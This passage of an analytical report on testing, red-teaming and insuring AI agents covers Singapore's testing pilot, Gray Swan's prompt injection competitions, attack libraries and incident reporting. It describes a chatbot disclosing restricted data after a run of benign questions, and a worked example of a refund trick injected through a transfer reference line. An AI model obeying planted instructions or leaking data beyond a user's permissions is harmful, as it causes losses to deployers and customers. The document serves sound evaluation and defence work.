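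AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* gives unusually detailed findings for one of the 13 cases. City Developments, a Singapore property company, built a chatbot that answers managers' questions about sales, leases, hotels and finances. One AI agent checks what a user may see and passes the question to another agent that handles the relevant part of the business. The testing firm Knovel Engineering used seven accounts with different permissions to check, for instance, whether a user limited to property data could learn a hotel's revenue. It ran about 1,000 interactions, and people marked the results pass or fail.

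The chatbot generally refused direct requests for restricted data, and it refused an indirect request at the start of a conversation. But it complied when Knovel made the same indirect request after several legitimate questions, a failure that single-question tests would have missed.

Knovel also reported that the chatbot gave inconsistent figures, but its main example is weak. The chatbot gave the average remaining lease at one property as 0.02 years and then as 0.0177 years, which are the same to two decimal places. It also sometimes answered "unknown" when the figure existed, which is a clearer failure.

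City Developments closed the gap in access and fixed the inconsistent figures. Knovel then repeated its tests and found that the chatbot, which had previously explained its answers properly, now refused to explain how it had reached them. Knovel might have missed this if it had retested only the repaired functions. Even this account omits how many of the 1,000 interactions failed, so an insurer can't calculate a failure rate from it.

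### Time, access and secrecy

Many pilot pairs spent a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. Published figures for individual applications vary widely:

| Application | Size of test | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| AskMax, tested by PRISM Eval | About 27,000 prompts | About 50 hours each for tester and airport, plus a week for the chatbot's developer |
| Hospital summariser | About 100 reports | About 30 hours in total |
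| Synapxe's health chatbot | About 500 benchmark cases and 750 for adversarial tests | About four weeks, with $220.80 of cloud computing |
| CityInsights | About 1,000 interactions | About 240 hours for the tester and 50 for the company, including a second round |

Skilled labour was the main expense. At an assumed $200 an hour, 50 to 100 hours of work would cost $10,000 to $20,000, the top of which is close to the $21,000 for tests in the earlier premium example. The CityInsights test would cost $58,000. An insurer could justify this for a large policy, but not for a small vendor paying a premium of $5,000.

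Testers often had limited access to the applications. Five pairs had a slow or unreliable connection to the application. Confidentiality was also a common obstacle, and sometimes kept testers from seeing the application's instructions or even using the application. Four pairs lacked detailed records of the steps between question and answer.

The organisers did not ask for the test results. Three deployers remained anonymous, including a multinational insurer with a road safety chatbot, and some testers didn't want to reveal their attack methods. The successor programme also keeps results confidential, although participants must publish some details of their methods (AI Verify Foundation, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2025). The foundation wants to build a market for AI testing, and the testers want customers, so the published accounts probably leave out some embarrassing details.

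### Using the results elsewhere

An insurer couldn't use the published accounts to rank the applications, because each deployer chose risks to suit its own application and each pair used its own data and measures. AI Verify Foundation (2025) notes, in its account of a Malaysian customer service chatbot, that an attack success rate is hard to interpret without results from comparable systems.

The published cases also don't show whether two testers would reach the same result. AskMax had two testers, but they looked for different things. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists three deployers that returned that year, each with a new testing firm. The hospital and the technology company NCS brought new applications, while Fourtitude, the company behind the Malaysian chatbot, again tested a customer support chatbot, but this project concerned safeguards adapted to different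 countries.

The sandbox's entry rules make repeat tests less likely, because an application must make a "net new contribution" to the organisers' knowledge. This rule helps the organisers learn about more kinds of AI, but an insurer would learn more if two firms tested the same application without seeing each other's results. Participants in the pilot had asked for standards under which two testers would agree.

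A second buyer can still reuse a test's design. Another hospital that follows the same guideline could use SoftServe's eight facts and three checks, as long as it used its own reports and its own doctors supplied the answers. An insurer could ask an applicant for the confidential results as a condition of cover. NCS's *Assuring trustworthy AI* describes how the company collects its results into evidence packs for regulators and the people responsible for deployment. An underwriter could request the same pack and check it for the items in the evidence file described earlier.

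### Starter kits and accredited testers

IMDA has tried to make tests more consistent by publishing voluntary guidance. The draft "starter kit" that accompanied the pilot's findings covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and attacks through prompts. The final kit, published in January 2026, added a fifth, which Spritle's *Lessons from IMDA's LLM Testing Starter Kit* lists as bias in decision-making. In April 2026, Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

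Singapore released a second kit, for AI agents, on October 14, 2026. It covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). These checks are closer to what the bank needs than the pilot's tests of written answers.

On the same day, IMDA presented an accreditation scheme for testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, had announced it in May. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that the foundation will assess firms' technical skill against guidance such as the starter kit, review their reputation and finances, and charge no fees. Alex Leung of Vulcan, one of the firms interested in the scheme,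 said many testers may simply run public benchmarks or generic attacks against a client's system.

Accreditation could help buyers avoid such firms. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* accredits testing firms, not the applications they test. A skilled firm can still run a narrow test if the client orders one, so the bank would need to check that the firm had tested refunds. The foundation doesn't sell tests or insurance, so it has less of a conflict of interest than AIUC, though it may be reluctant to reject firms while it is trying to build the market. It could check its scheme by giving the same application to two accredited firms and publishing how far their results differed.

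## A public red-teaming competition and the life of an attack library

In Singapore's pilot, one testing firm usually examined one application for a few weeks. Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security tests and filters, instead offers prizes to members of the public who attack many AI agents at once. It keeps a selection of the successful attacks, along with scoring rules, in a test library that it can reuse on other systems. An evaluator could start testing a new banking agent with thousands of attacks that have already worked elsewhere, although those attacks don't stay useful for long.

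### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 language models, which the organisers had set up as agents in 44 simulated jobs. One agent was a medical clerk with access to patients' records. Each agent had rules to obey and simulated tools, and participants had to make it do something forbidden, such as disclose another patient's record. In some scenarios they talked to the agent directly. In others they could only use indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the agent would read, such as a calendar entry.

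The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was the main sponsor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed to the $171,800 in prizes, so developers helped pay for attacks on their own models. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

Software judged whether an attack had succeeded by checking the agent's tool calls or its text. Where that wasn't enough, three language models voted. Participants could appeal, first to a stronger model and then to a person at the Institute. Appeals could correct only wrongly rejected attacks, because participants had no reason to appeal a success. When Zou and colleagues read some of the successes, they found a few that broke the rules. In one scenario, an attack counted only if the agent knowingly overcharged for insulin, but some participants had deceived it into thinking the price was legal. Those attacks shouldn't have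 counted in the competition, but an insurer might still have to pay for the overcharging.

The results table in Gray Swan (2025) adds up to 62,137 successful attacks in 1,797,957 conversations, or 3.5%. The success rate ranged from 1.47% against a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Every model failed at least once in every scenario.

Zou and colleagues also give an average success rate of 12.7%, without explaining why it is so much higher than 3.5%. The two rates may have different denominators. In a newer Gray Swan competition, participants could try an attack as often as they liked and ask for a judgement only when it seemed to have worked. Successes made up 3.2% of all conversations but 12.8% of those submitted for judging. An insurer comparing two vendors' attack success rates has to check that both use the same denominator.

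### Newer results

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the newer competition, which covered only indirect attacks. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide what it had done from its user.

| | 2025 competition | Newer competition (paper of March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
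| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1,798,000 | About 272,000 |
| Successes | 62,137 | 8,648 |
| Lowest rate | 1.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Highest rate | 6.5% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The 17-fold difference between models in the newer competition would matter to a vendor choosing which model to rent. A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition, and its employees are among the paper's co-authors, along with people from OpenAI and Meta. The organisers again hid the models' names so that participants couldn't go easy on a favourite.

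These rates don't apply directly to the banking agent. Participants knew exactly which action they had to cause and could read the conversation before they planted their instructions. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off their filters, so it tested models rather than deployed systems. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single planted message, but the claim is too strong because red teaming can't rule out a better attacker.

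### From 3% to 97%

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and n attempts are independent of each other, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently succeeds at the 2025 competition's rate of 3.5%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 97%. From the same results, a vendor could advertise that its agent resists more than 96% of attacks, and a critic could reply that 100 attempts will almost certainly break it.

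The vendor's figure is misleading because an attacker can try again and because it averages beginners with experts. The five leading participants in 2025 each finished with 924 different successes. This equals 22 times 42, so they probably broke every model in every scenario that counted towards the ranking.

The critic's figure is misleading because attempts aren't independent. Suppose that attacks never succeed on half of an agent's tasks and succeed 7% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is still 3.5%, but after 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has broken only about half of them.

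Published results for repeated attempts fall below what independence would predict. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures from a newer one:

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
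|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The two benchmarks use different attacks, so the fall from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 doesn't measure progress. On the newer benchmark, the best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, failed 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20%.

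Anthropic also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser-agent test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios are a fair sample, the rule of three means the same attacks could still work in up to about 2% of similar ones.

A bank should ask for the attack success rate after repeated attempts, broken down by task, because a weakness in the refund tool costs more than a weakness in a greeting. It may not get these figures. VentureBeat compared what four large developers had published by mid-2026, and only Anthropic gave rates for repeated attempts.

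### One attack, several models

Attacks often work on models other than the one they were written for. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) puts the share that transfer at 15% to 50%. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models in their competition. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

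Some attacks also work against agents doing different jobs. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An insurer that covers agents built on several developers' models therefore reduces its accumulation risk less than it might expect.

### How a library grows

An evaluator can collect attacks from its own testers, competitions and reports of real incidents. It then has to confirm that each one worked. For the banking agent, this means checking that the payment software sent the refund, because the agent may report a refund that was never sent.

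The evaluator should also run each attack several times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked at least half the time, but not always. The competition was too large for each attack to be run more than once.

Next, the evaluator removes duplicates. Dziemian and colleagues deleted only exact copies that participants had used against the same model in the same scenario, so an attack with one word changed counted as a new entry. Unless the evaluator groups close variants, one popular attack can dominate the agent's score. The evaluator should still record how many times testers found each kind of attack, because it will need those counts to estimate what the testers missed.

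The attacks then need classifying. In the newer competition, language models labelled the attacks and sorted the labels into nearly 1,000 groups, which the researchers reduced to 27 strategies. Classifying attacks by strategy helps a developer find the cause of a failure. An insurer would also want to classify them by the loss they produce, such as an improper refund or the disclosure of customers' data.

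Competitions count all successful attacks equally, regardless of how much harm they would do, so the evaluator has to add a severity score. An attack that obtains $180 from the bank should score far lower than one that exposes 10,000 customers' account details, even if the second works less often. The score should also reflect whether the attacker can repeat the attack and whether the bank can reverse the result.

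The evaluator reruns the library after each update to the agent. If an attack used to work half the time, one failed attempt after an update is almost no evidence that the vendor has fixed the fault. Five failed attempts in a row would happen only about 3% of the time if the attack's success rate hadn't changed.

Eventually the evaluator retires attacks that no longer separate weak systems from strong ones. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks from the 2025 competition for a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). Most of the models they tested broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. The Japanese news site TechFeed reported that by the summer of 2026, Claude models resisted so many of the attacks that Anthropic had switched to a new benchmark, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic's models lead on the new benchmark, which the company developed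 with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes.

Retired attacks still have some use. An evaluator can run them with little effort to check that an update hasn't brought back an old fault, and the attacks may still work on weaker models.

### What to share and what to hide

A vendor can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about, so sharing attacks with vendors protects their customers. Publishing them also lets other evaluators check a result and saves small firms from having to find the same attacks again. But criminals can use published attacks too. A vendor can also train its model to refuse the known attacks without making it any better at resisting new ones, and the model's test score would then make it look safer than it is.

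Zou and colleagues planned to run ART as a private leaderboard for both reasons. Gray Swan nevertheless gave the full set of attacks from 2025 to the developers that had sponsored the competition. It shared less from the newer one:

| Recipient | What Gray Swan shares |
|---|---|
| AI developers in the competition | Attacks on their own models and on models that anyone can download |
| UK and US government institutes | All the competition data |
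| The public | The testing software and 95 attacks that beat Qwen but no closed model |

This arrangement keeps the most transferable attacks from the public, but it has a drawback. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 would be especially useful to Anthropic's competitors, because so many of them also work on the competitors' models.

An evaluator can limit the problem by hiding part of its library from the vendor. Suppose it has 400 successful attacks on the banking agent and gives the vendor 300, keeping 100 of the same kinds. If the repaired agent blocks 98% of the attacks the vendor has seen but only 60% of the hidden ones, the vendor has mostly blocked individual attacks without fixing the underlying weaknesses. If the agent blocks about 98% of both, the repairs probably also work against attacks the vendor hasn't seen, at least those of the same kinds.

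An evaluator can't keep its attacks hidden forever, because it has to send them to the agent to run the test, and the vendor or the model's developer can usually read them in its logs afterwards. The contract should therefore forbid both companies from training on test conversations, although a breach would be hard to detect. If a hidden attack reveals a weakness, such as a leak of customers' data, the evaluator should promptly tell the vendor what went wrong and withhold only the variants it needs for the next test.

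### How a library goes stale

An attack library loses value partly because developers train their models on known attacks. The sponsoring developers received the 2025 data so they could test their next models, and Claude's later scores on ART may partly reflect training on those attacks. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which were also sponsors, used the same data, that training can't fully explain Claude's scores, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much each company relied on the data.

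A change of model can also make attacks obsolete. When Dziemian and colleagues ran their 2,679 attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the competition, 16% worked, compared with 45% on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison slightly favors the newer model, because the library included attacks that participants had developed against the older one. But these made up at most 14% of the library, too few to account for the whole difference. An evaluator that relied on the old library would find fewer faults in the new model, partly because the model was safer and partly because nobody had yet looked for its particular weaknesses.

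Attackers also adapt to defences. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attackers easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0% on earlier tests. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives this as a reason to keep changing security tests. CAISI worked on the analysis and will use the attack data to improve its own tests.

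### Estimating what the testers missed

The evaluator can use its records to estimate how many kinds of failure it has yet to find. Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts on the banking agent and 400 succeed. Of those 400, 20 are the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is:

share of further successes that will be new kinds ≈ kinds found exactly once ÷ all successes = 20 ÷ 400 = 5%

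Of the 400 successes, 20 were each the only one of their kind, so any of those 20 would have been the first of its kind even if it had come last.

The 5% is a share of successful attempts, not of all attempts. Since 4% of attempts succeed, about one attempt in 500 (0.2%) should reveal a new kind of failure. Even if the vendor completely fixed every known kind, the same testers would still succeed at about that rate. With 1,000 independent attempts, they would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

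The estimate depends heavily on what the evaluator counts as a kind. If it sorts 400 successes into 27 broad strategies, each strategy may contain at least two, and the estimate falls to zero. If every difference in wording makes a new kind, the estimate approaches 100%. The evaluator should count two attacks as the same kind if the same fix would stop both. It also has to use the counts from before it removed duplicates, because a library that keeps one example of each kind would make every kind look as if testers had found it only once.

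The estimate also assumes that the search stays the same, with similar people trying similar things for similar rewards. But once the vendor has fixed the common faults, a determined attacker will stop trying them and look elsewhere. A thief will also concentrate on refunds, while someone competing for prizes may prefer whatever is quickest to break.

Even in the newer competition, successes against several models began to come faster after a few thousand attempts, perhaps because participants had found an effective approach and started reusing it. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of attacks that worked across many scenarios, and four of the groups each came from a single person. An estimate made before one of those people joined couldn't have accounted for the attacks that person would find.

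The Good-Turing estimate is therefore more useful for managing a test than for predicting what criminals will find. If it falls from 5% to 0.5%, the evaluator should probably stop paying the same testers and hire some with different skills. An insurer shouldn't read 0.5% as the chance that a criminal will find a new attack.

### Is a private library a lasting advantage?

Companies that test AI have a commercial interest in saying that nobody else can match their collection of attacks. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* tells customers that its network of more than 23,000 people finds vulnerabilities "your internal team can't". There is some support for this, since a few participants found most of the widely effective attacks, and a larger network is more likely to include people like them. A library can also serve many customers, because attacks that beat the strongest models tend to work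 on weaker ones, and many businesses will keep using older or cheaper models after the leading developers have moved to newer ones.

But the attacks themselves are cheap to replace. The newer competition offered $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successes, which is less than $5 each before the cost of staff and computing. Other companies can hold competitions too, and the security company CrowdStrike scheduled one with $100,000 in prizes for September 2026. Trout and colleagues say new vulnerabilities emerge on a timescale of about four months. Their argument that insurance claims data soon go out of date applies at least as well to attacks, because a vendor can make them worthless with one update.

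Gray Swan's plans to keep buying new attacks also suggest that the old ones aren't enough. Dziemian and colleagues intend to update their benchmark every quarter through new competitions, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a challenge with $300,000 in prizes in October 2026.

The attacks in a library therefore do mostly lose their value soon, but the records that go with them remain useful. A rival can buy new attacks within weeks, but it can't go back and measure how last year's agents responded to last year's attacks, or how long each vendor took to repair a fault. If an insurer could match those records with later claims, it might learn which kinds of failure cost money. An insurer choosing an evaluator should ask for that history and for the number of attacks testers have added since the latest models came out, which is much more useful than the total size of the library.

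## Incident databases, vulnerability reports and insurance claims

An attack library contains failures that testers caused on purpose. When an AI system fails with real customers, the failure goes into other records, if anyone writes it down. Insurers need those records because tests can't show what a failure costs.

Suppose a bank customer sends himself $1 and types an instruction into the transfer's reference line, telling the agent that the bank has approved a $90 refund. When he later asks about his fees, the agent reads the transfer, obeys the instruction and pays him. The trick works about three times in ten. He tells his friends, and the bank pays 500 of these refunds, or $45,000, before an employee notices. A failure like this could appear in at least five kinds of record.

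### Five records of one failure

| Record | What it would probably contain | What it would probably lack |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the vendor | The wording of the instruction and how to repeat the trick | The bank's losses, and whether other vendors' agents have the same fault |
| Entry in a public list of software vulnerabilities | The affected product and versions, and the repair | How many people used the fault and how much they took |
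| AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures | A summary of the event, with the companies' names | Technical details, and any loss the bank kept quiet |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI | The thief's method, step by step | The cost to the bank |
| Insurer's claim file | The dates, the loss and the amount paid | The exact model version and instructions |

None of the five would normally include the number of conversations the agent had handled.

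A fault is most likely to be repaired if it is reported to the vendor, but the person who finds it may have nowhere to send the report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% of the vendors had no channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Ten policies accepted reports of prompt injection, which includes the refund trick, and four excluded them.

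A report that the bank's agent gave a wrong fee would be much less likely to be accepted, because only one policy accepted hallucinations and six excluded them. According to Amazon's policy, such problems have "no clear application security impact", and a vendor could hardly pay a reward for every wrong answer. But wrong answers may lead to many of the insurance claims involving the bank's agent, and most security programmes don't collect reports of them.

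If a fault affects several companies, the finder can also report it to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps companies coordinate their response. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 reporting forms, including CERT's. They range from seven questions on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on MITRE ATLAS's. Only CERT and Google ask whether the fault is already public, although the organisations that receive reports said they needed to know this to decide what to handle first.

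The AI Incident Database takes submissions from journalists, users and researchers. The bank's loss would probably appear there only if a newspaper wrote about it. Piao and colleagues matched 320 of the database's incidents to 47 of the vendors they studied. Most of the incidents concerned unsafe content, whereas vendors' policies and academic papers focus on technical attacks.

The insurer's file would contain the exact loss, but the bank may not report it. If the bank's policy has a $50,000 deductible, the insurer would pay nothing on a $45,000 loss, and the bank would have little reason to file a claim. Even if the insurer pays a claim, its file may not show what caused the loss. Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim.

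### Why software practice fits AI poorly

Each step in handling a software flaw is harder when the software is an AI agent. With ordinary software, the person who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the maker. The maker reproduces the flaw, repairs it and publishes an entry that names the affected versions, so that customers know to install the repaired version.

The agent may not fail when the vendor checks. A vendor employee who tries the refund trick three times has a 34% chance of seeing no failure, and may then close the report. Five of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, including Meta, cited a lack of reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI flaws. A finder should therefore report the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, for example 12 successes in 40 attempts.

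It is also hard to tell which version failed. A bank can look up the version of its accounting software, but it may not know that a developer has changed the model behind its AI agent. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached it through a website, a direct connection or another company's product. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

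The same instruction may work on other vendors' agents, as many attacks from Gray Swan's competitions did. Researchers who had found such flaws asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them, and were often told to fill in several forms. There was little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. A second bank could therefore lose money to an attack that the first bank's vendor had known about for months.

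Finally, a repair may only make a failure rarer. Suppose the vendor adds a filter that cuts the trick's success rate from 30% to 3%. A thief who used to need about three attempts now needs about 33, which is still easy if a program makes them. Recording the fault as "fixed" would mislead an insurer, while recording it as "not fixed" would give the vendor no credit for the improvement. The entry should give both rates, with the date and number of attempts for each.

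Some faults can be fixed completely outside the model. As with the refund limit, the payment software could enforce the rule, in this case by checking the bank's records for an approval. Most wrong or harmful answers have no equivalent check. Google warns in its policy that it may not be feasible to fully prevent jailbreaks, in which a user's prompts get a model to break its safety rules.

### One form for everyone

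*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) argued that reporting an AI flaw was neither simple nor consistent from one organisation to the next. FLARE-AI, a free reporting system, follows that paper in accepting every kind of flaw, including wrong fees as well as security holes. Piao and colleagues list three reforms that researchers have called for: standard reports, legal protection for the people who make them, and a way to relay reports along the supply chain.

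FLARE-AI is intended to provide the standard report and the relay. The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence. The answers determine which questions come next. Only six answers are compulsory. The system then produces a machine-readable report and can send it to any developers, security agencies and databases the finder chooses.

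Several of these organisations helped design the system and have promised to connect to it. Longpre and colleagues tried early versions on security researchers, who used them to report flaws they had already found. The team has not yet measured whether the system produces more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI ranks first in their survey for the range of information it collects, but they chose the criteria. Even with a good form, an outsider won't know what the bank has lost or how many conversations the agent handles.

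Legal protection is usually a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the vendor's rules. In Piao and colleagues' sample, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws included one, compared with 18% of the other policies. About one in five of all vendors, including those with no policy, offered a safe harbour. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher who wanted to try the refund trick on the bank's website would need the bank's permission too.

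### How anaesthetists pooled their claims

Insurance claims have contributed to safety research before. Trout and colleagues give the example of American anaesthetists, whose malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s. In 1984 the American Society of Anesthesiologists and the University of Washington began building a database of closed claims, which are claims an insurer has finished handling. Anaesthetists gather details from malpractice insurers and summarise the events that led to each injury. By 2015 the database had 8,954 cases, according to OpenAnesthesia's *Closed claims*.

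The pool revealed patterns that a single insurer might have missed. A 1997 review, *Patient Injuries from Anesthesia Gas Delivery*, found 72 cases involving the equipment that delivers anaesthetic gas. The most common cause of injury was a breathing circuit that was wrongly connected or had come apart. In 76% of the cases, the patient died or suffered permanent brain damage. The reviewers judged that using monitors, or using them better, would have prevented 78% of the injuries. But they knew how each case had ended, and hindsight tends to make accidents look easier to prevent.

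The project recommended safer practices based on its findings, and Trout and colleagues report that anaesthetists who adopted these practices had their premiums cut by 15% to 25%. The pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and the capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath, became especially important. The capnograph helps reveal when a breathing tube has been placed in the gullet instead of the windpipe.

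Trout and colleagues also say that deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that the project and similar efforts by insurers are widely regarded as a major reason. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than they suggest, because the project began only in 1984 and other parts of surgery were improving too. *Mortality and cardiac arrest rates of emergency surgery* lists better infection control, drugs and critical care among the possible reasons for falling death rates.

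The claims can't settle the question, because they show only the mix of injuries among patients who claimed. Death and permanent brain damage made up 56% of claims in the 1970s, 42% in the 1980s and 32% in the 1990s. That share could fall even if just as many patients died. For example, it would drop from 42% to 32% if claims for death or brain damage stayed at 42 while other claims rose from 58 to 89. OpenAnesthesia adds that the fall in brain injuries didn't directly correlate with the use of the two monitors, although breathing problems became a less common cause.

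Trials haven't settled whether pulse oximeters prevent deaths. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review of trials in which oximeters reduced cases of low blood oxygen by 33% to 67% but had no statistically significant effect on deaths. The trials were too small to detect an effect on deaths. If anaesthesia kills 1 patient in 10,000 and a monitor halves that rate, a trial would need about 470,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

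Studies that count all patients, not just those who claim, suggest that anaesthesia really did become safer. *Anesthesia-Related and Perioperative Cardiac Arrest in Low- and High-Income Countries* combines studies of almost 12 million patients. In high-income countries, the rate of cardiac arrests caused by anaesthesia was more than two-thirds lower in the decades after 1990 than before. The project probably contributed to this fall, but nobody has measured how much.

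Its clearest success was in finding causes, which didn't require knowing how many anaesthetics doctors had given. AI insurers could do the same. If claims from ten banks all involved instructions hidden in transfer references, the insurers could require every customer to block such instructions, even without knowing how often thieves tried them.

### Incidents without a denominator

To set a price, an insurer needs a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the amount of use. Suppose a database lists ten failures of the bank's agent and 30 of a competitor's. If the bank's agent handled one million conversations and the competitor's handled ten million, the competitor's agent failed less than a third as often per conversation, even though it has three times as many listed failures.

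The number also depends on how many failures anyone records:

recorded failures = use × failures per use × share of failures recorded

If recorded failures double, the agent may have become less reliable, but it may also have more users or more attention from journalists.

The AIUC index described at the start is meant to separate reliability from use. Its incident side averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and one series each from OpenAI and Anthropic, based on data such as moderation actions, banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. Its usage side averages five: Gemini users, ChatGPT users, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on access to models. AIUC counts the spending twice to balance the consumer figures. Where a series has a 2023 value, AIUC sets that value to 1, so the index measures growth and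 can't provide a failure rate.

Trout and colleagues also compare some of the series in pairs:

| Comparison | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Incidents per unit of use, compared with the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole index, 2023–2025 | 3.8 times | 19 times | 20% |
| AI Incident Database and business spending, 2023–2025 | About 2 times | 25 times | 9% |
| Lawsuits and business spending, 2023–2025 | About 3 times | 25 times | 12% |
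| OpenAI's moderation and ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | 88% |

Only the last row is based on incident and usage data from the same company. Its ratio fell by about 12% in a year, much less than the whole index, which fell by an average of 56% a year. But OpenAI finds more violations when it looks harder, so the last row may understate the improvement.

Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio with one or two series left out, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. No single series is therefore responsible for the result, but this check can't detect a bias that several series share. The researchers suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of failures because AI errors get less coverage as they become routine. Without the database, the 2025 ratio is 31% of its 2023 level instead of 20%, so some of the apparent improvement may come from journalists losing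 interest.

Reliability would have failed to improve only if the share of incidents that the index captures had fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level. That is a large drop, and some of the company figures have the opposite bias because they count harms the company prevented. Reliability has therefore probably improved, but an insurer shouldn't rely on the estimated size of the improvement.

The index is even less useful for pricing the bank's policy. Most of its usage data come from consumer products, and the number of banned accounts doesn't show how often an agent misquotes a fee. It also counts a trivial incident the same as a ruinous one, even though Trout and colleagues themselves warn that the largest losses appear to be growing.

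They propose a better database, with estimated losses, root causes and technical logs for each incident. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, in its submission to the Financial Stability Board, would add near misses, the time taken to detect the failure and the safeguard that limited the loss. Neither list includes how much the system was used. The vendor has that figure in its logs, and an insurer could ask for it at every renewal.

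### Why companies keep failures to themselves

Publicising the 500 refunds would embarrass the bank and might attract more thieves. If a failure has harmed customers, a written account of the cause could also help them sue. Companies can have their lawyers commission the investigation and then claim legal privilege, which protects some communications with lawyers from disclosure in court. Trout and colleagues cite *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022) as evidence that insurers have sometimes helped the companies they insure hide damaging information. Many lawsuits also end in private settlements.

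Insurers also withhold claims data from each other for commercial advantage, as they did in cyber insurance. US antitrust law allows them to share it, since the McCarran-Ferguson Act lets insurers pool claims data. Trout and colleagues argue that withholding data makes little sense when AI data go out of date so quickly, but AIUC is a young company and would probably gain more from a shared database than a large insurer with its own records would.

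They also argue that much AI incident data is less sensitive than cyber data, because an attacker can't use a hallucination rate. That reasoning applies to misquoted fees but not to the refund trick, which anyone could copy from a detailed report.

Most of the proposed remedies exist only in part:

| Remedy | Progress |
|---|---|
| Safe harbour for researchers | About one in five AI vendors offered it in 2025 |
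| Anonymous reporting | Three of the 12 forms in the FLARE-AI survey allow it, but a US government scheme for AI was still only a proposal in July 2026 |
| One report for many recipients | FLARE-AI has a working demonstration and commitments from some recipients |
| Shared insurer database | Large insurers set up CyberAcuView for cyber claims in 2021, but one for AI was still a proposal in July 2026 |
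| US centre for sharing information on AI threats | The federal AI Action Plan recommended one, but work appeared to have stalled by July 2026 |
| Compulsory reports of serious incidents | The EU AI Act includes them for high-risk uses, but much of the data will go only to regulators |

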